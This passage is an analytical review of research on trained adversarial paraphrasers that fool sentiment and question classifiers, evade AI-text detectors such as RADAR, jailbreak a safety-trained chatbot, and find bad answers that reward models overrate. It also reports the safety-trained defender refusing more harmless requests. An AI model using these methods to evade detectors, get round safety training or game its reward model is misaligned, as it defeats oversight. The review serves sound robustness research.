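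The phrase hints at a redeeming quality without naming one. The contrast check had ruled out "nonetheless", and the generator had found a substitute that was not on the list of forbidden phrases and added only 23 characters. A person would probably still call the review negative, so the victim model may really have misclassified it, but the sentence is obviously unfinished.

Roth and colleagues note that such phrases appear in many outputs and that they would prefer rewrites tailored to each original. This repetition is a milder form of mode collapse. The outputs differ because the generator still copies the subject of each review, but it keeps using the same trick. A defender who noticed the trick could filter it out much more easily than 48 different paraphrases.

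The decoding method also affected the results. Sampling produced fewer distinct rewrites as training went on, probably because the generator increasingly concentrated its probability on a few words. High-diversity beam search produced the least fluent text and, surprisingly, less variety than the low-diversity version, because many of its outputs were broken in similar ways. Roth and colleagues conclude that low-diversity beam search best balances success, variety and fluency. On film reviews, though, its success rate was at most 57.7 percent, so the 85.5 percent success rate came from a method they do not recommend overall.

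### Nine word-level attacks under the same checks

Morris and colleagues showed with TextFooler that an attack can look stronger simply because its constraints are looser. Roth and colleagues therefore built nine word-level attacks in TextAttack and applied the same five checks to them as to the trained model. These attacks also could not change a word twice or replace stop words. The table shows five of the nine attacks.

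| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes: success | Queries per text | Financial PhraseBank: success | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, greedy search (based on TextFooler) | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| Words from a language model, greedy search (BAE-R) | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| Synonyms, beam search | 79.4% | 327 | 64.8% | 498 |
| Synonyms, genetic algorithm (IGA) | 86.9% | 512 | 76.1% | 860 |
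| Language model with insertions and deletions, beam search | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Trained paraphraser, best run | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

The trained model did much better than word-level attacks that used a similar number of queries. The strongest word-level attack had a higher success rate on both datasets, but it needed 20 to 28 times as many queries per text. These counts exclude the queries used to train the generator.

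The trained model also found many successful rewrites of each original, on average 19.6 out of 48 for film reviews and 27.6 for financial news. Roth and colleagues present this as an advantage of generating whole texts, but it is partly due to the setup, because TextAttack stops after the first success. The counts also overstate the variety of successful attacks if many of the rewrites end with the same phrase.

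Using identical checks makes the comparison fairer but not neutral. Roth and colleagues developed two of the checks by watching the trained model's failures, but they did not study the word-level attacks' failures in the same way. A word-level attack that inserts misleading words could exploit other loopholes that a length limit would not close.

### Where, or how, to find Rider College

To test the method on something other than sentiment, Roth and colleagues attacked two classifiers trained on the TREC question dataset. The classifiers sort questions into six categories by the kind of answer each one calls for: abbreviation, entity, description, human, location or number.

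| Attack | BERT: success | Queries | DistilBERT: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE-R | 88.5% | 32 | 89.3% | 30 |
| Strongest word-level attack | 91.2% | 150 | 94.1% | 130 |
| Paraphraser before training | 42.2% | 48 | 47.4% | 48 |
| Trained paraphraser | 95.8% | 48 | 97.9% | 48 |

These results are averages over three seeds, so they are better evidence of typical performance than the sentiment results. But every attack did well here, and even the untrained paraphraser succeeded on more than 40 percent of the questions. One reason may be that a small change to a question can change the kind of answer it calls for.

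One of the successful examples in the paper does this. The generator turned "Where does one find Rider College?" into "How does one find Rider College?", and the classifier's prediction changed from location to abbreviation. Roth and colleagues say their model kept the meaning in this example.

*Learning Question Classifiers* (Li and Roth, 2002) defines the categories by the answer a person is looking for. Someone who asks "where" wants a place, while someone who asks "how does one find" wants a way of doing something, which belongs under description. The dataset follows this rule. In *TREC QC*, a published copy, "Where is the Loop?" is labeled as a location and "How can I find a list of celebrities' real names?" as a description. The correct label of the new question is therefore almost certainly description, not location.

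The rewrite fails as an adversarial example if the correct label has changed. One could argue that it hasn't, because directions to a college also reveal where it is, and Li and Roth admit that the boundaries between categories are not always clear. The classifier did make a mistake, since "abbreviation" is wrong for both questions. But an automatic count would also have recorded a success if the classifier had correctly answered "description".

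One of the other two examples keeps its label: "How do the Japanese call Japan?" is unidiomatic English for "What do the Japanese call Japan?", but it has the same answer. In the third, a question about how to get information on electric vehicles became "can someone help me get free technical information about electric vehicles?" This is a request for help, and Li and Roth explicitly leave out questions that call for an action, so it is unclear whether any of the six labels fits.

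Word-level attacks have the same problem. The strongest one changed "How can I get" to "When can I get" in the electric vehicle question. The classifier labeled the new question "number", which is correct because that category includes dates.

None of the five checks protects against this. A question contains no claim that another question could contradict, and changing one short word hardly affects the similarity score or the length. An attack on a question classifier would need a check on the type of answer, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine.

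### Three co-authors check the labels

Roth and colleagues checked by hand whether rewrites of the financial news preserved the label. Three co-authors, one a native English speaker and two proficient in English as a second language, judged the rewrites without knowing which method had written each one. They decided by majority whether an investor would see the same sentiment in the rewrite as in the original.

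They used rewrites of 41 originals. The trained model and the strongest word-level attack had fooled the victim on all 41, and the untrained paraphraser had done so on 18. Since the generators can produce dozens of successes per original, a program grouped similar ones and picked roughly 6 to 12 to represent them.

The trained model's rewrites kept their label in 59 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for the word-level attack and 100 percent for the untrained paraphraser. The next table combines these figures with the success rates for low-diversity beam search, the decoding method used in the human check. The last column is the rough chance that the attack succeeds on a text and that a randomly chosen successful rewrite keeps its label.

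| Method | Automatic success rate | Labels preserved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| Trained paraphraser | 80% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongest word-level attack | 91% | 50% | 46% |

By this estimate, reinforcement learning still makes the attack about three and a half times as effective, rather than six. An attacker's several rewrites of the same text might include a faithful one, but a person would need to pick it out.

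The difference between 59 and 50 percent is too small to show that the trained model is more faithful than the word-level attack. TextAttack returns one text per original, so the 50 percent figure comes from about 41 texts and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The 2022 paper called the trained model's examples "human-preferred", which these numbers barely support.

The untrained paraphraser's perfect score is not quite comparable either, because it comes only from the 18 originals it could flip, for which a light rewording was enough. Such easy originals made up 44 percent of the sample but only 13 percent of the test set (with the same decoding), so the 59 percent may be too high for the test set as a whole.

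Some disagreement about labels is normal for this dataset. Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013) created it in *Good Debt or Bad Debt* with 16 annotators who had studied business. Pairs of annotators agreed 98.7 percent of the time when choosing between positive and negative, but only 75.2 percent when choosing between positive and neutral. A company's plain statement of good news could be labelled either positive or neutral. But ambiguity alone can't explain the 41 percent of changed labels, since the same three people accepted everything the untrained paraphraser wrote.

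The printed examples suggest a more direct explanation. The original sentence, "In addition, the company will reduce a maximum of ten jobs", is negative. In the trained model's versions, the company "will also see success in" cutting the jobs or "will benefit from reducing ten jobs". An investor should read either version as good news, and the victim model also classified them as positive. The generator had learned to add favourable wording, which the NLI model did not flag as a contradiction because the jobs are still cut.

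Other financial rewrites are much better. Changing "the tendency is towards more developed packaging" to "the trend is towards more developed packaging" changed the victim's prediction from neutral to positive, although the two mean the same. Another rewrite replaced "decreased to" with "were limited to" in a sentence about net sales falling from 59.9 million euros to 49.8 million, and the prediction changed from negative to neutral. The numbers still show the fall, so an investor would hardly be misled.

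Larger studies of word-level attacks also find that many successful attacks change the label a reader would give. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative, without showing them the originals at that stage. The participants correctly labelled 88.8 percent of unaltered reviews, 85.9 percent of those altered by TextFooler, and only 55.4 percent of those altered by BAE or CLARE, against 50 percent for guessing. BAE and CLARE take their replacements from a language model, as does the strongest attack in Roth and colleagues' comparison. Such a model chooses words that fit the sentence, so it can replace "brilliant" with "dull" and reverse the review's meaning.

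In *TCAB* (2022), Asthana, Xie and colleagues had crowd workers rate texts from twelve attacks. The original label still applied to only 48 to 52 percent of the sentiment texts, counting a neutral rating as a changed label, but to about 81 percent of the abusive comments. One attack, for example, replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a short review of some acting. Changing a single adjective can change the sentiment of a short review, while a comment with several insults usually remains abusive after an attack changes one of them.

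## Training the victim on the rewrites in TPRL and RADAR

People who run a classifier can repair it by attacking it themselves and training it on the results. In *adversarial training*, they add successful rewrites to the training data, each with its original's correct label, and retrain the classifier. Rewrites that change the correct label do more harm here than in an attack. If a rewrite turns a negative review into a positive one, an attacker only counts a false success, but a defender who trains on it as "negative" teaches the classifier a mistake. About 41 percent of Roth and colleagues' rewrites of financial news, for example, would have had the wrong label.

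Kassem and Saad built TPRL (Targeted Paraphrasing via Reinforcement Learning), a rewriting model whose rewrites are used to train the victim. This training made five classifiers somewhat better at handling TPRL's rewrites, but they still misclassified more than half of them. Hu and colleagues went further with RADAR, a detector of AI-written text. They trained the rewriting model and its victim, the detector, in turn, so that each kept adapting to the other. RADAR detected paraphrased text much better than older detectors did, even when the paraphrases came from a model it had not trained against.

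### A paraphraser trained on dissimilar pairs

Kassem and Saad wanted rewrites that differed from the original in both wording and structure, so they were strict about which paraphrase pairs their model learned from. They began with 560,550 pairs from seven datasets, including Quora questions and Twitter posts, and removed every pair in which the two sentences

- shared more than half of their words,
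- kept the shared words in much the same order,
- had a cosine similarity below 0.5, or
- shared more than 70 percent of their three-word sequences.

That left 96,073 pairs, about one in six. They used most of these to fine-tune FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google had trained to follow instructions, and then trained it further with PPO.

Some of the trained model's rewrites change the sentence structure. From "william shatner as a pompous professor is the sole bright spot", it produced "the only bright spot of the movie is william shatner in a pompous professor". (Kassem and Saad removed capitals and punctuation from the texts.) Apart from "in" replacing "as", the meaning is the same, but the rewrite starts with the bright spot instead of Shatner.

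### What mutual implication measures

The reward for rewriting x as x′ gives equal weight to fooling the victim and preserving the meaning:

r = 0.5 · (1 − p(y | x′)) + 0.5 · MI(x, x′)

Here p(y | x′) is the victim's confidence in the correct label y, and MI is the *mutual implication* score:

MI(x, x′) = ½ [P(x entails x′) + P(x′ entails x)]

An NLI model estimates both probabilities. One sentence entails another if accepting it means having to accept the other as well.

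The idea comes from *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021). Nighojkar and Licato start from inferentialism, the philosophical view that a sentence's meaning depends on what follows from it and what it follows from. On this view, two sentences with the same meaning should entail each other, so they count sentences as paraphrases only if the entailment holds in both directions.

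A low similarity score does not mean that the meaning has changed. Nighojkar and Licato showed this by paying crowd workers up to a dollar for each sentence that meant the same as a given one but looked as different as possible. An NLI model had to classify the two sentences as entailing each other, and their score on BLEURT, a learned similarity metric, had to be low. The workers managed this for 75 percent of the sentences they received.

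For an attack, the opposite error, accepting a rewrite that changes the meaning, is worse. Kassem and Saad point out that BERTScore, a similarity measure based on BERT's embeddings, gives a high score to "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop". Neither sentence entails the other, so their mutual implication should be low. Checking both directions also matters. "I bought an iPad" entails "I bought something", which loses most of the information, and only the reverse check would detect that loss.

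Nighojkar and Licato require entailment in both directions, whereas Kassem and Saad average the entailment probabilities for the two directions. With an average, a rewrite that follows from the original but leaves out half of it can still score about 0.5. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect on the reward. The original is a negative review: "The photography is lovely, but the characters are totally estranged from reality."

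| Rewrite | Original entails rewrite | Rewrite entails original | MI | Victim's confidence in "negative" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.525 |
| "The characters have lost all touch with reality, however lovely the photography." | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.725 |
| "The photography is lovely." | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.740 |
| "The photography is lovely and the characters feel real." | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.495 |

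The rewrite that contradicts the original scores lower than an exact copy, so the reward discourages it. But the rewrite that drops the complaint scores slightly higher than the faithful one that fools the victim. Kassem and Saad match the length of each rewrite to the original, which should rule out one this short, but a longer rewrite could replace the complaint with more praise for the photography.

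Before adversarial training, Kassem and Saad discard rewrites with a mutual implication below 0.5. The shortened review scores exactly 0.5, so it would stay in the training data with the label "negative".

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 also encourages ordinary language, as does a separate tool that picks, from ten versions of each text, the one with the best fluency and adequacy for the reward calculation. Neither checks the correct label directly.

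### Small changes in ordinary accuracy

Kassem and Saad used five datasets: film reviews with two labels (SST-2), film reviews with five (SST-5), AG News, offensive tweets, and hate speech from a web forum. The victims were two sizes of BERT, two sizes of its successor RoBERTa, and the large version of the later DeBERTa-v3.

For each victim and dataset, TPRL trained a generator, used it to rewrite the training texts, and removed the rewrites that failed the mutual implication filter. It then trained a new classifier from scratch on the original texts and the remaining rewrites. The rewrites added an average of 359 texts to the 6,920 reviews in SST-2 and 3,825 to the 120,000 articles in AG News.

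Kassem and Saad report ordinary test accuracy for 23 of the 25 combinations. It rose in 19 and fell in 4, with changes ranging from −1.4 to +2.8 percentage points and an average gain of about 0.5. One of the missing combinations is BERT-base on hate speech, where the generator never learned to fool the victim and its rewards stayed low, which they call "generator collapse".

They present the gains as a consistent improvement, but they report only one figure per combination, and retraining a classifier with a different random seed can easily shift its accuracy by half a point. They also found that the gain had no clear relationship to the number of rewrites added. The results do suggest that adding the rewrites did little damage to ordinary accuracy.

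The comparison methods did worse by this measure. SCPN is the syntactic paraphraser of Iyyer and colleagues, and StyleAdv rewrites sentences in styles such as poetry or song lyrics. Training on their rewrites usually lowered ordinary accuracy, but some of the worst results look like failed training runs. Four scores on offensive tweets are all 72.09 percent, three on SST-5 are all 23.07 percent, and two on SST-2 are both 49.91 percent. Different sets of rewrites are unlikely to produce identical scores unless the classifiers were giving every text the same label.

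All nine of these scores come from BERT-large or RoBERTa-large, so the size of the classifier may have contributed to the failures. RoBERTa-large also failed with TPRL, scoring the same 72.09 percent when Kassem and Saad trained it on tweets that a generator had rewritten to fool BERT-base.

### Better against its own rewrites

The next table shows how well the classifiers handled adversarial test texts before and after adversarial training. In each column, the same method produced both the training rewrites and the test texts. The untargeted paraphraser is the same FLAN-T5 model without reinforcement learning.

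| Classifier | TPRL | StyleAdv | SCPN | Untargeted paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.84 → 42.28% | 30.62 → 54.28% | 69.37 → 68.70% | 64.43 → 66.24% |
| BERT-large | 41.51 → 44.36% | 29.97 → 51.73% | 70.86 → 68.00% | 64.89 → 64.35% |
| RoBERTa-base | 37.27 → 43.41% | 29.29 → 57.42% | 95.53 → 74.01% | 67.52 → 67.27% |
| RoBERTa-large | 40.27 → 49.22% | 28.02 → 52.28% | 82.49 → 75.55% | 89.78 → 90.19% |
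| DeBERTa-v3-large | 34.66 → 47.82% | 36.79 → 45.33% | 74.77 → 75.01% | 63.38 → 64.83% |

Training on TPRL's rewrites raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, with gains ranging from 2.9 for BERT-large to 13.2 for DeBERTa. Even after training, every classifier misclassified more than half of TPRL's texts.

StyleAdv produced much larger gains on its own texts, 21 points on average. This may be because its texts, such as reviews in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, are easier to learn to recognise, so the gains don't show that StyleAdv is the better defence. A fairer comparison would test every retrained classifier on every method's texts, but Kassem and Saad do not report one.

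DeBERTa classified 63 percent of the untargeted paraphraser's texts correctly, compared with 35 percent of TPRL's. The difference is an uncertain estimate of how much reinforcement learning added to the attack. The untargeted rewrites failed the mutual implication filter on three of the five datasets, so the two figures may come from different mixtures of datasets.

Not all of the remaining errors show that the classifiers are weak. Their accuracy on SST-5 was only 53 to 58 percent even without an attack, since "positive" and "very positive" are hard to tell apart, even for people. Some rewrites may also have changed the correct label. If a rewrite makes a negative review positive, a classifier that classifies it as positive is counted as wrong because the official label is still negative.

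The retrained classifiers may also be less robust than the table suggests. Kassem and Saad trained each generator against the original classifier, then tested the retrained classifier on that generator's style of rewriting. An attacker could train a new generator against the retrained classifier and look for weaknesses that the first generator missed.

### How many rewrites kept their sentiment?

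To check the labels, Kassem and Saad showed 100 adversarial texts from SST-2 to three annotators, who decided by majority vote. They judged 72 percent of TPRL's rewrites valid, compared with 51.5 percent for SCPN and 32.2 percent for StyleAdv.

These percentages come from only 36, 33 and 31 texts. TPRL's lead over StyleAdv is large enough to be convincing, but its lead over SCPN (about 26 valid texts out of 36, against 17 out of 33) could be due to chance. The check also covers only film reviews, so it is unclear how often the original labels still fit the rewrites in the other datasets.

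It is also unclear what the annotators judged. Kassem and Saad write in the main text that the annotators decided whether the sentiment matched the original. But under the instructions in the appendix, they were to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, and to answer "yes" even if the match was only partial. The shortened review about lovely photography partly matches its original, so it could pass under these instructions even though its sentiment changed.

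If the 72 percent figure is right and also applies to the training rewrites, 28 percent of the added labels were wrong. A classifier that always gave the right answer would score only 72 percent against those labels. Part of the improvement after adversarial training could come from the classifier learning patterns in the generator's rewrites, including the wrong labels that go with them. Kassem and Saad could have tested this by retraining only on rewrites whose labels people had confirmed.

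One of the printed examples shows how a rewrite can change the meaning but keep the label. The original review complains about repetitive films but praises *The Bourne Identity* for showing that "a fresh take is always possible". The rewrite ends with "the identity of bourne proves that you dont need to reinvent the wheel". This garbles the film's title and nearly reverses the reason for the praise. The review is still positive, so the example is suitable for training a sentiment classifier, though it would be a poor paraphrase for almost any other purpose.

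The automatic scores are mixed on whether reinforcement learning made the rewrites lose meaning. TPRL's mutual implication averaged about 90 percent for every victim, close to the untargeted paraphraser's score for most of them. But TPRL was trained to maximise this score, so a high value is not independent evidence that the rewrites kept their meaning. On cosine similarity, which was not part of the reward, TPRL scored lower than the untargeted paraphraser with four of the five victims. With RoBERTa-large, for instance, the scores were 71 and 78 percent.

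Kassem and Saad argue that cosine similarity misses equivalent meanings when the wording differs, and Nighojkar and Licato's experiment supports this. But the generator could also have gotten the same scores by learning to exploit the NLI model's errors. Kassem and Saad also asked GPT-3.5 to rate the similarity of 100 rewrites from each method on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave a 4 or 5 to 52 percent of TPRL's, 45 percent of SCPN's and 22 percent of StyleAdv's. These ratings support the human ranking, but they put TPRL only slightly ahead of SCPN.

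### Using one victim's rewrites to train another

Training a separate generator for each classifier takes a lot of compute, so Kassem and Saad also tested whether a generator trained to fool one classifier could supply training data for another. They report 17 such pairings on SST-2, and the second classifier's ordinary accuracy rose in 14 of them. BERT-large, for example, went from 91.43 to 93.24 percent when trained on rewrites aimed at RoBERTa-base, but only to 92.58 percent when trained on rewrites aimed at BERT-large itself.

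Kassem and Saad conclude that the learned attack is universal. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured accuracy on ordinary reviews, not how often the rewrites fooled the second classifier. Extra paraphrases might raise that accuracy by giving a classifier more varied text to learn from, whether or not they fool it. It would also be surprising if training on a universal attack's rewrites helped another classifier more than the intended target.

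### RADAR trains both sides in turn

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem of the outdated generator by training it again whenever the victim changes. Their victim is a detector that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. RADAR has three models:

- A *target language model* supplies machine-written text and does not change during training. It receives the first 30 tokens of a human document and continues from there.
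- The *paraphraser*, which starts as the pretrained model T5-large, rewrites the machine-written text.
- The *detector*, which starts as RoBERTa-large, reads a text x and returns D(x), the probability that a person wrote it.

Hu and colleagues used 160,000 web documents as human text. In each round of training, the paraphraser rewrites machine-written texts and receives D(x) for each rewrite as its reward. After collecting 256 samples, the training program updates the paraphraser with PPO and then updates the detector on the same samples. It repeats this cycle and keeps the paraphraser and detector from the point where the detector did best on separate validation texts.

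The paraphraser minimises

L_G = −E[min(clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε), ρ) · A] − γS

where ρ and clip have their usual meaning in PPO, A is the reward after normalisation across the stored samples, and S is an entropy bonus like the one in Google's question rewriter, with a small weight γ of 0.01.

The detector minimises

L_D = −E[log D(x_h)] − λE[log(1 − D(x_m))] − λE[log(1 − D(x_p))]

for human text x_h, machine-written text x_m and its paraphrase x_p. Each term is large when the detector is confidently wrong. If it gives a paraphrase a 0.9 probability of being human, the last logarithm contributes 2.3 before weighting, but at a probability of 0.1 it contributes only 0.1. Every human text comes with two machine-written ones, so Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 to balance the two classes.

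RADAR is a full GAN, unlike Wong's spam system. GAN training can be unstable, but both losses settle in the run that Hu and colleagues plot.

### Why the missing meaning term matters less

The paraphraser's reward depends only on the detector. It has no term for preserving meaning and no KL penalty, so the paraphraser would get the same reward for a human-sounding text on a different subject.

In a sentiment attack, unfaithful paraphrases would spoil the training data because their labels could be wrong. In RADAR, the label records whether a human or a machine wrote the text. A machine-written text is still machine-written however much another machine changes it, so even an unfaithful paraphrase has the right label. But someone who wants to disguise a text usually needs to keep its meaning, so training on unfaithful paraphrases might not prepare the detector for realistic ones.

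The label can still be doubtful when a text mixes human and machine writing. Hu and colleagues show a news report about a car crash that is almost identical to the human original, with a few extra words at the end. Their detector gave it only a 0.3 percent chance of being machine-written. This is a detection failure only if the whole report counts as AI-written.

Hu and colleagues also checked the paraphraser's writing with GPT-3.5, which rated sentences from four trained versions as more human-like than those from the original T5-large. The trained versions also scored higher on a standard question-paraphrasing test, which compares outputs with reference paraphrases. These results are some evidence that training did not turn the paraphrases into nonsense. But the rating covered only how human the sentences sounded, and the test questions are much shorter than the documents in RADAR's training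 data.

### An unseen paraphraser

To see whether the detector also worked against a paraphraser it hadn't trained with, Hu and colleagues tested it on text paraphrased by GPT-3.5. They report AUROC, averaged over four datasets and eight target language models. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

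| Detector | No paraphrasing | RADAR's paraphraser | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

The log rank method measures how predictable each word is to a language model. It was the best detector on unaltered text, but paraphrasing lowered its score below 0.5, meaning it tended to rate human text as more machine-like than the paraphrases. RADAR's score hardly changed when GPT-3.5 rewrote the text.

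Hu and colleagues describe this as a 31.64 percent improvement over the best existing method, from 0.651 to 0.857. That method, entropy, did no better than guessing on unaltered text, so nobody would have relied on it in practice. OpenAI's detector is a more realistic comparison, and RADAR beat it by 0.23 on text paraphrased by GPT-3.5.

RADAR did slightly worse than the best detectors on unaltered text. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off with robustness, but their results suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. In one set of experiments, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.937 on unaltered text and from 0.892 to 0.920 on paraphrased text. But they found this by comparing settings on the evaluation datasets, so the improvement might be smaller on new text.

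The headline results also assume that the defender knows which language model wrote the text, because Hu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each model. A detector sometimes worked well on another model's output. On unparaphrased text from LLaMA-7B, the detector for Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA-7B, performed 95 percent as well as the detector trained for LLaMA-7B. On unparaphrased text from Vicuna-7B, the LLaMA-7B detector performed only 68 percent as well as the Vicuna-7B detector.

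The main comparison does not show how much the alternating training contributed, because RADAR differs from OpenAI's detector in both training text and method. A more informative comparison would be with a detector trained on the same texts using a fixed paraphraser. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) suggests that this simpler approach can work well. In its experiments, detectors trained without paraphrases did much worse on paraphrased text, but training on texts that a fixed model had paraphrased once largely prevented the loss. Paraphrasing the training texts a second time added little.

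### An outside test of RADAR

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve detectors on more than six million machine-written texts. It set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts, then measured how many machine-written texts the detector caught. This is a stricter test than the AUROC because it allows few false positives.

RADAR caught 70.9 percent of the unaltered texts and 67.3 percent after paraphrasing. It lost only 3.4 points when a program replaced some words with synonyms, although its training had not included that attack. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, caught 79.6 percent of the unaltered texts but 43.5 percent after synonym replacement. Dugan and colleagues attribute RADAR's resistance to its adversarial training.

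This is better evidence of general robustness than RADAR's results on its own paraphrases, but the attacks in the collection were not aimed at any detector. Paraphrasing was also a weak attack on some other detectors. Binoculars caught slightly more texts after paraphrasing, and an older RoBERTa detector caught 16 points more.

RADAR's worst results came from an unfamiliar kind of text, not from an attack. It caught 99.9 percent of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4 percent of its film reviews, and it also did badly on film reviews by the three other language models in the comparison. Dugan and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern in which detectors work best on the kinds of text they trained on. Training against a paraphraser made RADAR less sensitive to changes in wording but did not make up for the gaps in its training data.

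As for more recent detectors, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, found that they remain unreliable against paraphrasers trained to evade them.

### Training a language model to defend itself

The same alternation can make a language model less likely to produce harmful content. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a defender while also training an attacking model. They rewarded the defender for responding safely to harmful requests and for answering ordinary ones helpfully, since without the second reward it could have scored well by refusing everything.

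The table shows how often the prompts in four safety benchmarks drew harmful content from the defender.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained against a 7B attacker | Trained against a 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The benchmarks did not come from the attacking model, so these results avoid the main weakness of TPRL's adversarial test. The defender improved on all four benchmarks, and it improved more against the larger attacker (14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion). The defender's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 73.5 to 73.3 percent.

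Training against the larger attacker also made the defender answer fewer harmless requests. Before training, it answered 99.2 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones. It answered 95.6 percent after training against the smaller attacker and 88.8 percent after training against the larger one.

The defender also did worse when the attacker started out weak. When Bullwinkel and colleagues began with an attacker that had no prior practice, the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1 percent over three runs, compared with 21.8 percent for the full method, and results varied much more between runs. Weak attacks are easy to deflect, so the defender's rewards were nearly all high and gave it little to learn from.

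The defender improved least on Do-Anything-Now, a collection of jailbreak prompts unlike those it was trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because the attacker had come to use only a narrow range of approaches, which two existing methods for increasing variety did not fix. They suggest adding more varied attacks from outside sources to the defender's training.

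## A trained attacker against reward models

A chatbot's developers can't ask people to rate every answer it writes during training. They use a *reward model* instead, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people or automatic checks have chosen one answer and rejected the other. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the two scores give the probability that one answer is better than the other:

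P(y₁ is better than y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, as do scores of 12 and 11, so a score means little on its own.

The scores then serve as the chatbot's rewards in training, usually with a KL penalty. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A rewriting model that attacks a classifier learns in the same way, so *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats the chatbot as an adversary of its reward model.

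An answer that a reward model overrates is an adversarial example against that model. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) set two conditions for such a failure: the answer must be clearly good or clearly bad, and the score must contradict this. The first condition serves the same purpose as label preservation in an attack on a classifier.

A trained attacker against a reward model writes an answer to a prompt rather than rewriting a given sentence. Instead of preserving an original meaning, it has to produce an answer that is actually bad. Drifting into nonsense spoiled Wong's spam rewrites, but it helps this attacker as long as the score stays high.

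### A second reward model as the judge of quality

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker of this kind in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, using a method they call Adv-RM. The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chatbot model. Because good answers also get high scores, its training reward must depend on some measure of true quality as well as on the score. Having people judge every sampled answer would be too expensive.

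Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this purpose. Separately trained reward models tend to agree on familiar kinds of text but make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones. Let R₁ be the victim's score and R₂ the second model's score, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's task is to

maximise E[R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)], subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

The threshold T(x) is the victim's average score for the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, so that a low score from the second model counts much more than a high score from the victim. They do this because rewarding any disagreement between the two models would work less well. For example, scores of 4 and 2 differ, but both indicate an excellent answer.

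For reinforcement learning, they turn the constraint into a reward with two cases:

- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the threshold
- R₁ − C otherwise, where C is a constant meant to make this the worse outcome

The paper gives C as −25, but subtracting −25 would add a bonus of 25, so one of the signs is probably a misprint. The table uses invented scores, a threshold of 0, λ = 10 and a deduction of 25.

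| Answer | Victim's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, both models score it highly | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bad, the victim overrates it | 0.5 | −3 | 30.5 |
| Bad, both models give it a low score | −2 | −3 | −27 |

Above the threshold, lowering the second model's score by 1 adds as much reward as raising the victim's score by 10. This trains the attacker mainly to find terrible answers that the victim scores slightly above average. Below the threshold, its reward still rises with the victim's score, so it can learn from failed attempts, unlike a generator trained with Roth and colleagues' pass-or-fail gate.

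Bukharin and colleagues train the attacker with RLOO, using four answers per prompt. They then keep only the answers that score above the threshold and whose value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's answers. If the starting model's values follow a normal distribution, about one in 40 of its answers would pass the second test.

### Prompt repetition, gibberish and missing punctuation

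Bukharin and colleagues measured success against a known standard by treating the scores of a large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label a set of answer pairs, then trained two smaller reward models on the labels, with the data in a different order for each. One was the victim and the other supplied R₂.

An attack passes the standard test if the victim scores one answer higher and the gold model scores the other higher. Two similar answers can meet this condition by chance. The strict test therefore requires the victim's score to be above average and the gold model's score to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The table shows the results on test prompts.

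| Attack | Standard test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 0% |
| Chatbot trained too long on the victim's score | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| StyleAdv | 0% | 0% |

In the same setup, disagreement between R₁ and R₂ was a useful sign of low quality only among the attacker's answers, where it was much larger. The correlation between R₁ − λR₂ and the gold score was −0.70 for those answers and close to zero (−0.05) for ordinary ones.

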